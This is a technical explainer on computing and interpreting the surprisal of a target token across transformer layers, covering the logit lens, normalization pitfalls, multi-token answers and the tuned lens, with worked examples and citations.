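# Surprisal across the layers of a transformer: measuring when and how an answer forms

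## What surprisal is and why a middle layer can be read for it

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of such a probability, so it is low for outcomes the model rates likely and high for those it rates unlikely. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models, produces these probabilities after its last layer, often the last of several dozen. Researchers can also convert the intermediate state of an earlier layer into probabilities in the same way, and so plot the surprisal of one chosen word from layer to layer. Some use this curve to study when a model arrives at an answer, and some hope to use it to measure how far to trust the answer. Both uses depend on what happens between the prompt and the final probabilities, and on whether an intermediate state means anything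 when decoded early.

### One prompt through the model

*Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a draft chapter of a textbook on language processing, uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" as a running example. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary, which are mostly common words and pieces of rarer ones. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up each token's row in a table of numbers, the embedding matrix, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In the largest GPT-2 (about 1.5 billion parameters), each row holds 1,600 numbers, so the prompt enters as five vectors of that length. The last vector, at "for", is the one that matters for predicting the next word.

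Every layer changes these vectors, and it does so by addition. A layer has two parts. Attention gathers a weighted sum of information from the current position and the ones before it; no other component moves anything between positions, so it is only through attention that "thanks" can affect what the model predicts after "for". A feedforward network then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector that it reads. Write $h_\ell$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ for what attention adds there and $m_\ell$ for what the feedforward network adds:

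$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

This running total is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so its final state is the embedding plus 96 additions. Newer models can be much deeper. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, according to *Transformers*, the architecture chapter of the same book (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

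Both parts of a layer read the stream through a normalization step, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. The stream itself stays unnormalized, and for that reason the usual design has one extra normalization after the last layer. Then comes the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying it by the normalized final state gives one raw score per token, the logit. (GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which has an odd consequence further on.) Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

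$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. For the example prompt, Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These four sum to 1, which is a textbook simplification, because a real model gives every other token in the vocabulary some probability.

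### From probabilities to bits

The surprisal of an outcome with probability $p$ is

$$S = -\log p$$

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and 1/8 has 3 bits. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. The rest of this report uses bits, except where a study reports nats.

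| Outcome | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| "the" | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| "your" | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| "that" | 0.08 | 3.64 |
| a one-in-a-thousand token | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| any token, with all 50,257 equally likely | 0.00002 | 15.6 |

The last row is a useful reference point. If a token has a surprisal of 20 bits at some layer of GPT-2, the distribution at that layer gives it a much lower probability than a blind guess would. This can only happen when other tokens have more than an equal share of the probability.

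Surprisal uses a logarithm for two reasons. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add. More importantly for a curve over layers, the logarithm makes changes at low probabilities visible. When a token's probability rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, its surprisal falls by 6.6 bits, but a plot of raw probability would look like a flat line at zero. A rise from one half to certainty lowers surprisal by only one bit. Surprisal therefore gives a lot of weight to changes that happen long before the token has any real chance of becoming the output. This helps show early movement, but a steep fall in surprisal can leave the token, for practical purposes, as unlikely as it was before.

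The same quantity drives training. At each position in the training text, the loss is $-\log p$ of the token that actually comes next, and averaging over positions gives the cross-entropy loss. Training a language model thus means adjusting its weights until real text has a lower average surprisal. Perplexity is the same average turned back into a count. For an average of $\bar S$ bits it equals $2^{\bar S}$, so 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8, the uncertainty of a fair choice among eight tokens. (Psycholinguists use surprisal as well, to predict how long people linger on a word.)

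Entropy is easy to confuse with all this. It is the surprisal to expect, on average, if the next token came from the model's own distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy in the four-word example is 1.75 bits, whichever word comes next in the text. If a model instead assigns probability 0.97 to "all" and 0.01 to each of the other three words, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. But if the next word is "the", its surprisal is 6.6 bits, because the distribution is concentrated on the wrong word. Entropy describes the whole distribution, while surprisal is always measured for a particular target. That target may be the correct answer, the model's own final answer, or the word that occurs in the text, and the curves for these targets can look quite different.

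### The logit lens

Everything so far concerns the last layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took GPT-2's final step and applied it to the states in between. The motivation was simple. The vectors at the bottom of the stack stand for tokens, since they come straight from the embedding matrix, and the vectors at the top stand for tokens too, since the model is about to convert them into logits. Perhaps the ones in the middle would also make sense as tokens. In the form that is now standard, the distribution at layer $\ell$ is

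$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's own final normalization. The post named this the logit lens. At the last layer the formula gives exactly the model's output, and at any layer the surprisal of a target $t$ is $-\log_2 p_\ell(t)$. The idea was in the air: a commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, a model that fills in masked words from the context on both sides, which had arrived at essentially the same technique a few months before.

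Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, contrast the logit lens with probing, where a researcher trains a separate small classifier on each layer to extract a label chosen in advance. The logit lens has the advantage that it has no trained parts of its own, so it cannot learn the answer itself. However, it can only decode what is already in the form that the final step requires.

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability, gives a schematic example in which the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the" and the top token at successive depths is "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". The formula on that page leaves out the normalization, and the 2020 post normalized each state but skipped the learned gain and offset. These details affect the surprisal. Without normalization, for example, it can fall just because the hidden state vector gets longer. If a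 vocabulary has two tokens whose logits differ by 1, the more likely token has a probability of 0.73 and a surprisal of 0.45 bits. Doubling the length of the hidden state without changing its direction increases the gap to 2, which raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the surprisal to 0.18 bits.

The main passage used to test the lens on GPT-2 was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Next came what nostalgebraist calls shallow guesses, which had the right part of speech or register but were the wrong word. Better guesses followed, often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. Some positions lacked one or more of these phases. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses in the intermediate layers included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the start of "an autoregressive", the guess was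 "oreceptor" before it settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess changed from an early "million" to a comma, although the text has "billion". In that last case, the surprisal at a layer depends on whether the target is the comma, which is the model's final answer, or the actual next word, "billion".

The post also plotted how the model's eventual first choice ranked at each layer. By the middle layers, the field of candidates had usually narrowed a great deal, though the order of the leading ones still changed. This evidence comes from plots of a few passages, read by eye, with no averages over a large body of text. It was persuasive as a first look, and in 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that let readers try the lens on other models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

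Under the lens, the decoded distribution changed abruptly at the bottom of the stack. Because GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, decoding the raw embedding returns roughly the input token itself, with nearly all of the probability. One layer later, the decoded distribution already resembled the final output more than it resembled the input, and it then converged smoothly. Jurafsky and Martin's description suggests a more gradual change, with the stream representing the current token in the earlier layers and usually the following token in the highest ones. The post measured the change with KL divergence, the average extra surprisal from using one distribution when the outcomes follow another. KL divergence is not symmetric, and two commenters asked for the comparison from the input's side. Measured that way, the jump was still visible but much smaller. The input token also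 often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. Another commenter sensibly suggested that the jump occurs because the embedding reflects a single word and the first layer is the first place where context can enter.

If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a surprisal curve that begins at the embedding starts very high for any target other than the input token, because the input token has nearly all the probability. Much of the drop at the first layer may therefore come from the input token losing probability and have little to do with the answer.

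### Why it can work, and why it need not

The residual stream is a sum, so the final state contains every earlier one:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Applying the final normalization and unembedding to $h_\ell$ gives the output the model would produce if all the layers above $\ell$ were deleted. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays in the total, in the same coordinates, unless a later layer cancels or alters it. The total must end up in coordinates that $W_U$ can decode. This is easiest if layers write in those coordinates from early on, and a layer that isn't needed can add zero.

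nostalgebraist adds a second reason, weight decay, a common penalty in training on the squared size of the weights. Under a squared penalty one change of size 4 costs 16, while four changes of size 1 cost 4 in total, so training favors many small steps over one big one. Together the two reasons would account for a shared coordinate system and a smooth approach to the output. They do not account for the sudden disappearance of the input token, as the post admits.

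None of this guarantees that the lens will work at a middle layer. Suppose that layer 20 rotated the whole vector, the later layers had weights adapted to the rotated version, and the last layer rotated it back. (A layer can only add to the vector, but it can add the difference between the old vector and a rotated copy.) The model would keep all the information intact and compute the same output for every prompt, but the lens would return meaningless distributions from layer 20 until the end. The training loss depends only on the final distribution, so it does not directly prevent this. Jurafsky and Martin likewise caution that the lens does not always work well, since nobody trained the internal states for this use, and it does poorly on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT-125M.

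A high surprisal in a middle layer can therefore mean either that the model has not computed the answer yet or that it holds the answer in a form that $W_U$ does not decode. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" to allow for this, describing the method as showing some of what is going on and expecting the activations to contain other information that logits over tokens would not reveal.

The post's best example of the difficulty is a copied word. GPT-2 receives a passage that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats the phrase up to "say". The model correctly predicts "plasma", but under the lens the word ranks low through almost all the layers and becomes the top guess only in the very last ones. In a second example, a text that keeps repeating itself, the repetition shows up only in the upper half of the layers, even after several rounds.

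At the position of the first "plasma", the token kept a strikingly high rank in the later layers, so it was still available for attention to copy. Jurafsky and Martin describe an attention component that would fit, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Here it would look back from the second "say" to the first and copy "plasma". The post predates the discovery of induction heads and does not test whether they were responsible. The post's guess was that early layers preserve rare tokens for later copying, but "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not survive nearly as well, which counts against it. Someone looking only at the final position would see "plasma" appear in the last few layers, but could not tell from the curve whether attention copied the word that late or copied it earlier in a form that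 the lens cannot decode.

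## How the surprisal of an answer is computed at each layer

Computing a surprisal curve takes one run of the model and some arithmetic on the hidden states. The difficulty is mostly in small choices, such as which position to read and which strings count as the answer. Papers make these choices differently, and some of the choices shift the curve by several bits.

### From one run to a curve

For an answer that is a single token, the steps are these:

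1. Choose the target token and the position to read. The state at each position predicts the token after it, so the right position is the last one before the answer.
2. Run the model once on the prompt and save the hidden state at that position after every layer (many papers say "block"). A model with $L$ layers yields $L+1$ states, $h_0$ to $h_L$, where $h_0$ is the embedding.
3. Apply the readout to each state. For the logit lens, this means the final normalization and then the unembedding. (Learned readouts transform the state first.)
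4. Turn the logits into probabilities with softmax, and take $-\log_2$ of the target's probability.
5. Compare the distribution from $h_L$ with the model's real output. The two should be the same.

Reading the surprisal one position off is an easy mistake. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe a browser tool that lets non-experts use the logit lens. They first held a workshop for philosophy graduate students, who found it confusing that a model predicts a next token at every position of the prompt and not only at the end. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three chat models whether news articles were real or fake. They put the article first and the question last, so that the model predicts the answer at the final token of the prompt.

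The states can be saved without a second run. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, use hooks, small functions that copy each layer's output during the forward pass. Layer numbering can differ between papers. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tells Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 28-layer model, not to use a certain word and tracks that word across the layers. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 27, so its "layer 27" is readout 28 in the numbering above.

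Rana's paper also lists the errors in its first version, which left out the chat template (the fixed markup that a chat model expects around a user's message) and applied the final normalization twice at the last layer. The second mistake is easy to make because some software returns the last state already normalized and some doesn't. In *Last layer hidden state*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who got 13 states from a 12-layer GPT-2 asked whether the thirteenth comes from before or after the final normalization. If it comes from after, a script that treats all 13 alike will normalize the last one again. This distorts the vector because the learned gain stretches some entries more than others, and the second pass stretches them again.

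The corrected version applies the normalization once and checks, for every prompt, that the last readout equals the model's output. *Estimating Prediction Confidence with Tuned Lens*, a tutorial for the Python library Inseq, instead decodes every stored state except the last and takes the last layer's logits from the model's own output. This guarantees a correct endpoint but removes the check, since an error in decoding the other states can no longer show up as a mismatch at the end. The check can confirm the position, the normalization and the unembedding, but not that the readouts from the middle layers mean anything.

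Rounding is a smaller concern. Rana ran the main experiments in a 16-bit number format, and running the same prompt in different batches gave next-token probabilities that differed by a median of 0.003 and by 0.18 in the worst of 250 cases. A change from 0.50 to 0.68 would lower surprisal from 1 bit to 0.56 bits. Riccio and Maturo (2026) used 32-bit numbers in *The Depth of a Prediction*, which compares surprisal curves with the time people take to read each word.

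### A six-layer example

Suppose a model has six layers and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and the correct answer to a question is a single token with the following surprisal curve. The numbers are invented.

| Readout | Surprisal (bits) | Probability | Fall since previous readout (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | |
| 1 | 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 in 256 | 4 |
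| 4 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The curve starts at 16 bits, the surprisal of a uniform guess over 65,536 tokens ($\log_2 65{,}536 = 16$). This token therefore has a probability of 1/65,536 at readout 0, but the whole distribution may not be uniform, because the other 65,535 tokens could divide the remaining probability in any way.

By readout 3, surprisal has fallen by 8 of the 15.5 bits it loses in total, but the answer's probability is still below 0.005. Surprisal falls most between readouts 3 and 4, while probability rises most one layer later, from 0.125 to 0.5. So even for this simple curve, the layer at which the answer "forms" depends on the scale, and any measure of depth has to choose one.

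Real surprisal curves can rise as well as fall, and many don't start at the uniform value. Riccio and Maturo report that the next word's surprisal starts at tens of nats in GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models (20 nats is about 29 bits). These models use the same embedding matrix for input and output, which favors the input token at readout 0.

### Why surprisal falls

For a target $t$ with logit $z_t$, taking the negative natural logarithm of the softmax formula splits the surprisal into two terms:

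$$S = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_t$$

The result is in nats. The first term, the log-sum-exp, is a soft maximum over all the logits. It exceeds the largest logit by at most $\ln N$, where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the excess grows as more tokens have logits close to the largest. The surprisal of the target is therefore the gap between the largest logit and the target's logit, plus this excess. When all the logits are equal, the gap is zero and the excess is $\ln N$. For a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that is 11.1 nats, or 16 bits again.

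(The formula is also the safe way to compute surprisal. In the common 16-bit "half precision" format, the smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$, so a program that first computes the probability of a 30-bit token gets zero, and then an infinite surprisal.)

Surprisal can fall because the target's logit rises or because competing tokens' logits fall. Suppose the target has a logit of 8, one competitor has 10, and 1,000 other tokens have 0. The target's probability is 0.11 and its surprisal is 3.1 bits. If the next layer lowers the competitor's logit to 4 and changes nothing else, the target's probability rises to 0.74 and its surprisal drops to 0.4 bits. On the surprisal curve, the layer appears to have promoted the answer, although it only suppressed a competitor.

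One can tell the cases apart by plotting the two terms separately or by looking at which tokens the probability came from. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so raising the target's logit has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering every rival's logit by the same amount. The cases differ only when some rivals' logits change relative to others.

Direct logit attribution divides the target's logit among the parts of the model. The final state is the sum of everything the layers added, so if the scale of the final normalization is fixed at its actual value, the contributions of the attention and feedforward outputs to $z_t$ add up to the final logit. Rana applied this method to prompts that forbade a strongly expected answer. The feedforward network in the last layer added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit when the model obeyed the instruction and 12.4 when it did not.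 Converting these figures into bits requires the log-sum-exp, because the same feedforward output may also have raised the logits of other words.

### The effect of normalization

The logits depend on the normalized state, so when the state grows, each part of it has less effect on them. If a target token has logit 10 and 1,000 other tokens have logit 0, the target's probability is 0.96 and its surprisal is 0.06 bits. Now suppose a layer adds a vector that is at right angles to the existing state, is four thirds as long, and contributes nothing to the logit of any of these tokens. The vector might carry information about grammar, or something another position will need.

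The new state is five thirds as long as the old one, by the Pythagorean theorem. Dividing by this greater length reduces the target's logit from 10 to 6, while the rivals stay at 0. This assumes the simpler normalization in Qwen and Llama models, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting their mean. The target's probability is now 0.29 and its surprisal 1.8 bits, even though the part of the state that encodes the answer has not changed.

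If a later layer removes the unrelated vector, surprisal falls from 1.8 bits back to 0.06, although the layer added nothing to the answer. A bump or dip of a bit or two in a logit-lens curve is thus weak evidence that the model's answer changed. Plotting the length of the hidden state next to the surprisal helps. Fixing the scale at its final value, as in direct logit attribution, removes the effect, but attribution measures what a component contributes to the final output, whereas the logit lens gives the output the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

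### What counts as the answer

The choice of target can by itself make the surprisal curve slope downward. The model's final answer is by definition the most probable token at the last layer, so its curve nearly always ends lower than it began. The correct answer's curve, however, may end high. In Rana's experiment, the target is a word the model should avoid, so low surprisal at the last layer means the model has failed.

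Many answers take more than one token. Lincroft and colleagues note that "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To score such an answer, one adds it to the end of the prompt, runs the model once, reads each token at the position before it, and sums. For an answer $w$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$ after a context $c$, Riccio and Maturo define the surprisal at readout $\ell$ as

$$S_\ell(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_\ell(t_j \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

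By the chain rule of probability, the surprisal of an answer is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. If the three tokens of an answer have surprisals of 4, 1 and 0.5 bits, the answer has a surprisal of 5.5 bits. Under the logit lens, the sum at layer $\ell$ is exactly the surprisal that a model cut off after layer $\ell$ would give to the whole answer, because the state after layer $\ell$ depends only on the layers up to $\ell$, at this position and the earlier ones.

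Summing over tokens gives longer answers a higher starting surprisal. In the six-layer model, a uniform guess gives a three-token answer 48 bits of surprisal and a one-token answer 16, so an average over answers of mixed length is hard to interpret. Riccio and Maturo control for the number of tokens in their statistics and repeat their main test on single-token words. Dividing by the number of tokens also helps, but the result no longer corresponds to the probability of the answer.

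Rana uses the simpler approach of tracking only the answer's first token across layers. This is quick and gives every answer the same starting point, but it cannot distinguish answers that begin with the same token. If a tokenizer splits both "Parma" and "Parson" after "Par", the first token's surprisal is the same for the two. It also misses cases where the model gets the first token right and a later one wrong. In Rana's data, 1,071 of the 2,500 prompts had a target whose preferred spelling was a single token, and the main results held on these prompts alone, so these limitations are less of a concern for that experiment.

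The sum above also doesn't include the space that closes a word, because in most current vocabularies that space belongs to the next token. A model that has produced "Paris" may still continue to "Parisian". Riccio and Maturo's correction adds the surprisal of a word boundary after the word and subtracts that of a boundary before it. For the final output, Rana multiplies the word's probability by the probability that the next token does not begin with a letter or a digit.

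The same word can also appear as several different tokens, depending on capitalization and whether there is a leading space. Their probabilities should be added before taking the logarithm. If " Paris" has a probability of 0.2, "Paris" 0.2 and "PARIS" 0.1, the word has a probability of 0.5 and a surprisal of 1 bit, but a curve for the first spelling alone would show 2.3 bits. The variants must not overlap. Rana's first version added up overlapping ones and had to cap the total at 1, which the word-ending factor in his second version fixes. Lederman and Mahowald, who track "yes" and "no", also count the Chinese equivalents when the model is Qwen. Otherwise, any probability on a Chinese "yes" would count against the English one.

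Multiple-choice questions also require choosing whether to score an option against the whole vocabulary or only against the other options. Suppose that at some middle layer "A" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "B" 1 in 10,000. Against the whole vocabulary, "A" has a surprisal of 10 bits. Rescaled so that the two options sum to 1, it has a probability of 0.91 and a surprisal of 0.14 bits. The restricted score only compares the options with each other, so a uniform guess between two options has a surprisal of 1 bit, compared with 16 bits for a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. The restricted score can be low even at a layer where the readout puts almost all of its probability on words that aren't options.

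Singh and colleagues computed the models' confidence in two ways, as the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary and as a probability rescaled over "A" and "B". For the large effects, the two methods gave calibration errors (average gaps between confidence and accuracy) that differed by at most about 0.05. For a small effect, the methods did not reliably agree even on its direction, and Singh and colleagues base no claim on it. They also note that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. Lederman and Mahowald's main layer-by-layer measure, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no", is also restricted to the answer words. This ratio can rise a thousandfold while both words remain very unlikely.

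### Surprisal compared with other measures

Researchers plot several measures by layer, including surprisal. The code in *Comparing prediction trajectories*, a page in the documentation for the Tuned Lens software library, draws four heatmaps for the same text: entropy, KL divergence, the probability of the top token, and cross-entropy. At a single position, cross-entropy is the surprisal of the next token in the text. The table below compares surprisal with the measures researchers most often use in its place.

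| Measure | Shows | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the target | Changes at any probability, however small | Whether the target is near the top |
| Probability of the target | Whether the target is a likely output | Nearly everything that happens below 1% |
| Rank of the target | How many tokens are ahead of it | By how much they are ahead |
| Logit difference from a chosen rival | The contest between these two tokens | All other tokens, and whether both are improbable |
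| KL divergence to the final output | How far the whole distribution still has to go | Whether the final output is correct |

Whether one plots surprisal or probability affects what one concludes about early layers. Rana plots probability, and all the curves lie near zero through layer 21 of Qwen. He takes this to mean that the model has not yet settled on any token and that nothing meaningful separates the prompts that will fail from those that will succeed. The plot does show that the word is not yet a likely output. But the curve in the six-layer example would also look flat on such a plot up to readout 3, even though its surprisal fell from 16 bits to 8. A probability plot therefore can't show whether the two groups of prompts already differ in those layers.

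Surprisal and probability differ more when they are averaged over prompts. If the target has a surprisal of 1 bit on one prompt and 9 bits on another, the mean surprisal is 5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 32. The mean probability is about 1 in 4, because it mostly reflects the prompts on which the model does well, while average surprisal is sensitive to those on which it does worst.

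Rank and surprisal constrain each other only loosely. At readout 4 of the example, where the answer has a probability of 1 in 8, it could be the top token or have up to six others ahead of it. At readout 3, it could be anywhere from first to 255th. The answer is certain to rank first only when its probability is at least one half (a surprisal of 1 bit or less), and at exactly one half it could be tied. A token can also rank first with a surprisal of 8 bits if the rest of the distribution is flat enough. A plot of top tokens would then show the answer at that layer, even though the readout gives it a probability of less than half a percent.

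The logit difference suits experiments with one natural alternative, such as "Rome" against "Paris". Another example in the documentation of Tuned Lens plots the difference in log-probability between a target and an "anti-target" at each layer. This is the same quantity as the logit difference, because the log-sum-exp is common to both tokens and cancels:

$$\ln p_t - \ln p_r = z_t - z_r$$

Unlike surprisal, it therefore doesn't change when a third token's logit falls. It is still affected by normalization, which shrinks the target's lead over each rival from 10 to 6 in the example with the unrelated vector.

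KL divergence needs no target at all. Written out for the final distribution $p_L$ and the distribution at layer $\ell$, it is

$$\text{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_j p_L(j)\, S_\ell(j) - H(p_L)$$

where $S_\ell(j)$ is the surprisal of token $j$ at layer $\ell$ and $H(p_L)$ is the entropy of the final output. The tokens that the model will end up favoring thus count the most. If the model finishes with all its probability on one token, the KL divergence at every layer is simply that token's surprisal. It always reaches zero at the last layer, and it does so just as smoothly when the model is wrong.

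## How the choice of readout changes the curve: logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens

The surprisal at a middle layer depends on the readout as well as on the model, and the same prompt can give very different curves under different readouts. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write the logit lens and the tuned lens as a single formula, and the Jacobian lens fits it too. Each applies an affine map (a matrix $M_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$) to the hidden state and then the model's own final steps:

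$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens leaves the state as it is, so $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero. For the tuned lens, researchers train $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on text. For the Jacobian lens, they calculate $M_\ell$ from the model's derivatives and leave out $b_\ell$. The last layer needs no map, so all three curves end at the model's real output.

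### Where the logit lens fails

As the first section showed, the logit lens gives the output the model would produce if every later layer added zero to the residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. The later layers may add roughly the same vector on every prompt. If so, the state that the logit lens decodes lacks this vector and can be unlike any state the unembedding had to decode in training.

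The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on several other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models, open counterparts to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI. Keeping the model's last layer as part of the readout helped only somewhat. Even with that change, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable top tokens before layer 21 when they ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on a passage from the paper that introduced the transformer.

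The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token itself. The surprisal of the answer then stays high through those layers, however far the model has got with the question. If the answer repeats the current word, as in "very very", its surprisal is low from the start, but this too reflects the input token rather than progress on the question. OPT uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 does too and its input token loses most of its probability after one layer.

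Even when the logit lens gives sensible words, it can favor some tokens over others regardless of the prompt. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues average each token's probability over a large sample of text, under both the lens and the final output, and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias is around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, even with the last layer kept in the readout. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

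Suppose that at layer 10 the lens gives " Paris" a probability 32 times too low on every prompt. Its surprisal there is log₂ 32 = 5 bits too high, and it will fall by 5 bits before the last layer even if the prompt has nothing to do with Paris. For a token whose probability the lens overestimates, surprisal tends to rise instead. These errors cancel if one compares the same token at the same layer on two prompts, but they don't cancel across the layers of a surprisal curve.

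The KL formula from the previous section gives a lower bound on the average effect. Averaging distributions over many contexts cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the mean divergence at individual positions is at least as large as the bias. For tokens drawn from the model's output, this mean divergence equals the average amount by which surprisal at a layer exceeds its final value. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, that excess is therefore at least 4 to 5 bits.

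One can partly correct for this by subtracting the word's average surprisal at the same layer, measured on unrelated prompts. Here is an invented example for " Paris" after a question about the capital of France:

| Readout | Surprisal on this prompt (bits) | Average on unrelated prompts (bits) | Advantage on this prompt (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| last | 1 | 13 | 12 |

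The raw curve falls by 13 bits from readout 10 to the end, but it also falls by 4 bits on prompts unrelated to France, which leaves 9 bits specific to the question. This correction is only partial because it subtracts a constant for each word and layer, while some of the distortion changes with the context. For example, in BLOOM the lens is biased toward the current input token, which changes with position. The corrected numbers also depend on which unrelated prompts are used, and they no longer correspond to probabilities that sum to 1.

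Belrose and colleagues argue that the bias is a problem for describing the sequence of distributions as the model changing its mind while it gathers evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, since anyone who knew the direction could bet against the agent and make money on average. Under the logit lens, the direction is predictable for every token that the lens underrates. An unbiased readout would pass this test, but it could still fail to track anything that deserves to be called belief.

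### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens starts by replacing the zeros with a constant vector for each layer, so that the readout is $\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$. A natural guess for $b_\ell$ is the average of what the later layers add. The unembedding turns a fixed vector into a fixed set of logits, so apart from the effects of normalization, the constant shifts each token's logit by the same amount on every prompt, raising neglected tokens and lowering favored ones. This is roughly the subtraction in the table, applied to the whole vocabulary at once.

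A constant can't help if a layer stores the information in different directions from those the unembedding decodes. Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes in the covariance of the hidden states, which measures how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, two entries with enormous variance appear at about layer 4 and dominate the covariance. With those two removed, the covariance drifts smoothly with depth, though in the models they examined it often changes sharply at the last layer. The large entries matter for surprisal because they can cause the final normalization to shrink the part of the state that encodes the answer, as the unrelated vector did in the previous section.

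The second step is therefore a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which maps the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

For the largest GPT-2, each $A_\ell$ has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million. A new unembedding trained for each layer would have about 80 million, and Belrose and colleagues found that this approach needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

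The model's own weights stay frozen during training. Each $A_\ell$ starts as the identity and each $b_\ell$ as zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. The training loss is the KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$$

The original recipe uses 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total, and takes under an hour on eight GPUs.

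The entropy term in the KL formula doesn't depend on $A_\ell$ or $b_\ell$, so training minimizes only the other term, the average surprisal at layer $\ell$ of tokens drawn from the final output. If training succeeds, the tuned lens gives the model's own predictions the lowest surprisal curve that an affine map at each layer can produce, averaged over the training text.

One could also train the maps to predict the actual next word, but Belrose and colleagues avoid this because it would reward the maps for extracting information that the model never uses. Suppose the model holds two facts that together imply the right answer, but fails to combine them and gets the question wrong. A map trained on right answers might combine them itself, and the curve would then seem to show that the model had the answer in the middle layers and lost it. A map trained on the model's own output should instead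 predict the model's wrong answer. It can still anticipate a later step of the model's computation, however, which is the main objection to the tuned lens.

The tuned lens predicts the output clearly better than the logit lens does. On Pythia models of several sizes and on GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity was lower at every layer and varied less between separately trained models. It also did substantially better on BLOOM 560M, whether or not the readout included the last layer, and its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was well below the logit lens's. These results are averages over ordinary text, where most positions are nothing like a question with a factual answer.

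Two lenses can match the final output equally well on average and still give different curves for the same word. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained two kinds of lens on GPT-2 Small with the same number of trainable weights. One uses a full matrix for each layer, and the other adds the product of two thinner matrices to the identity. Their KL divergences from the final output, averaged over the 12 layers, were almost equal at 0.543 and 0.539, but the two lenses had the same top token at only about 79% of positions.

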